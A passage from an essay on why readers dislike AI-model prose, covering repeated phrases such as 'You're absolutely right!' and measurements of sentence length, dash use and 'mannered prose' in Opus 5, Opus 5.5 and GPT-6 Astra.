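His account fits the Olmo results and the earlier finding that DeepSeek R1's reasoning suited other models better than people. It seems to conflict with the prover-verifier experiment, where learning to write for another model helped human judges. The reader's ability may explain the difference. The verifier was much weaker than the prover, so the prover had to spell out steps that a model writing for an equally capable reader can skip.

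If this is right, developers could keep using models as readers in training but choose weaker ones, though not as weak as the verifier that led to nonsense in that experiment.

### Tired of the same phrases

Another possibility is that readers can follow the prose but have seen its mannerisms too often. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the typical life cycle of a Claude phrase. Users notice it, someone files a bug report, a website tracks it, somebody prints it on a mug, and the phrase disappears from the next model. The most famous case is "You're absolutely right!", which began in July 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gave that reply to a user who had typed "Yes please" when asked whether to delete some code.

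That reply is a little silly but easy to understand. It became a joke because people saw it so often, so a phrase can annoy readers without being difficult. Jadhav also argues that only a new model can get rid of such phrases. That goes too far, since a one-line instruction greatly reduced Claude's use of "not X, but Y" in the tests described in the previous section.

cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, complains of "short punchy sentences", which is hardly a complaint about long or complicated grammar. He finds the same voice in Kimi K3, which he thinks learned from Claude's output, and wonders whether people are picking it up too. He also observes that Anthropic's own articles are easy to read and don't use this voice at all. He considers whether raters could have taught Claude the style by preferring one sentence to another, but doubts it, because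 centuries of readers never pushed human authors in that direction.

The two explanations make different predictions. If people are tired of the mannerisms, someone who has never used a chatbot should have no trouble with the prose, and heavy users should like it least. If the prose is too dense, newcomers should struggle most. Clark and colleagues suggest that people may get used to the unusual constructions as they read more of them. An experiment could test this by giving new and experienced users the same model-written passages and measuring both understanding and annoyance, but neither side has offered one.

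Each explanation fits some of the complaints. "Verified red against the original" is hard to understand the first time, especially for someone who doesn't write software, while "You're absolutely right!" becomes a problem only when it is repeated.

### What changed with Opus 5.5

Arena measured the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 in answers from its text leaderboard in August and September 2026. A second article by IT之家, *AI写作特征减少* (2026), gives the main results:

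| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |
| Dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |

Ten of Arena's 12 measures moved in the direction Arena regards as better. Sentences became shorter, but answers became about 6% longer, giving them the longest average of any Opus model in the comparison. By these averages, a typical answer grew from about 37 sentences to about 48.

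Opus 5.5's longer answers aren't necessarily worse. Replacing "verified red" with "I checked that each test fails on the original code" makes an answer longer without changing its content. Opus 5.5 may instead have added content or padding, and Arena's figures can't show which of these happened. Short sentences can also be dense, as in the two-word "Calendar it".

*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, also found that Opus 5.5's word choice was closer to people's than Opus 5's, while GPT-6 Astra's was further from people's than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) reports that the study compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for writing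 that uses metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement.

| | People | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human word choice | 0 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered prose | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

Of these three models, GPT-6 Astra had the least human vocabulary but the least mannered prose, so the two measures capture different things. Opus 5 gave its own articles the worst score, so the second row can't be explained by model judges often favouring their own writing.

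Graphite also counted words, phrases and patterns that a model used at least twice as often as people did. It found 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Kernion praised Opus 4.6, which had the most, and this suggests that such habits are not what makes prose bad. New habits replaced old ones. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5. This fits the life cycle Jadhav describes, so a list of banned phrases will soon be out of date.

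These measurements stop at models released in September 2026, and complaints continued after that. In mid-November, Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, quoted a call for new companies from Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. In the call, Jared Friedman writes that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics, and he blames the training rewards, as Kernion did. Friedman offers no measurements, and he complains that current models sound "more robotic" than those of 2024 and 2025, which may not make their explanations harder to follow.
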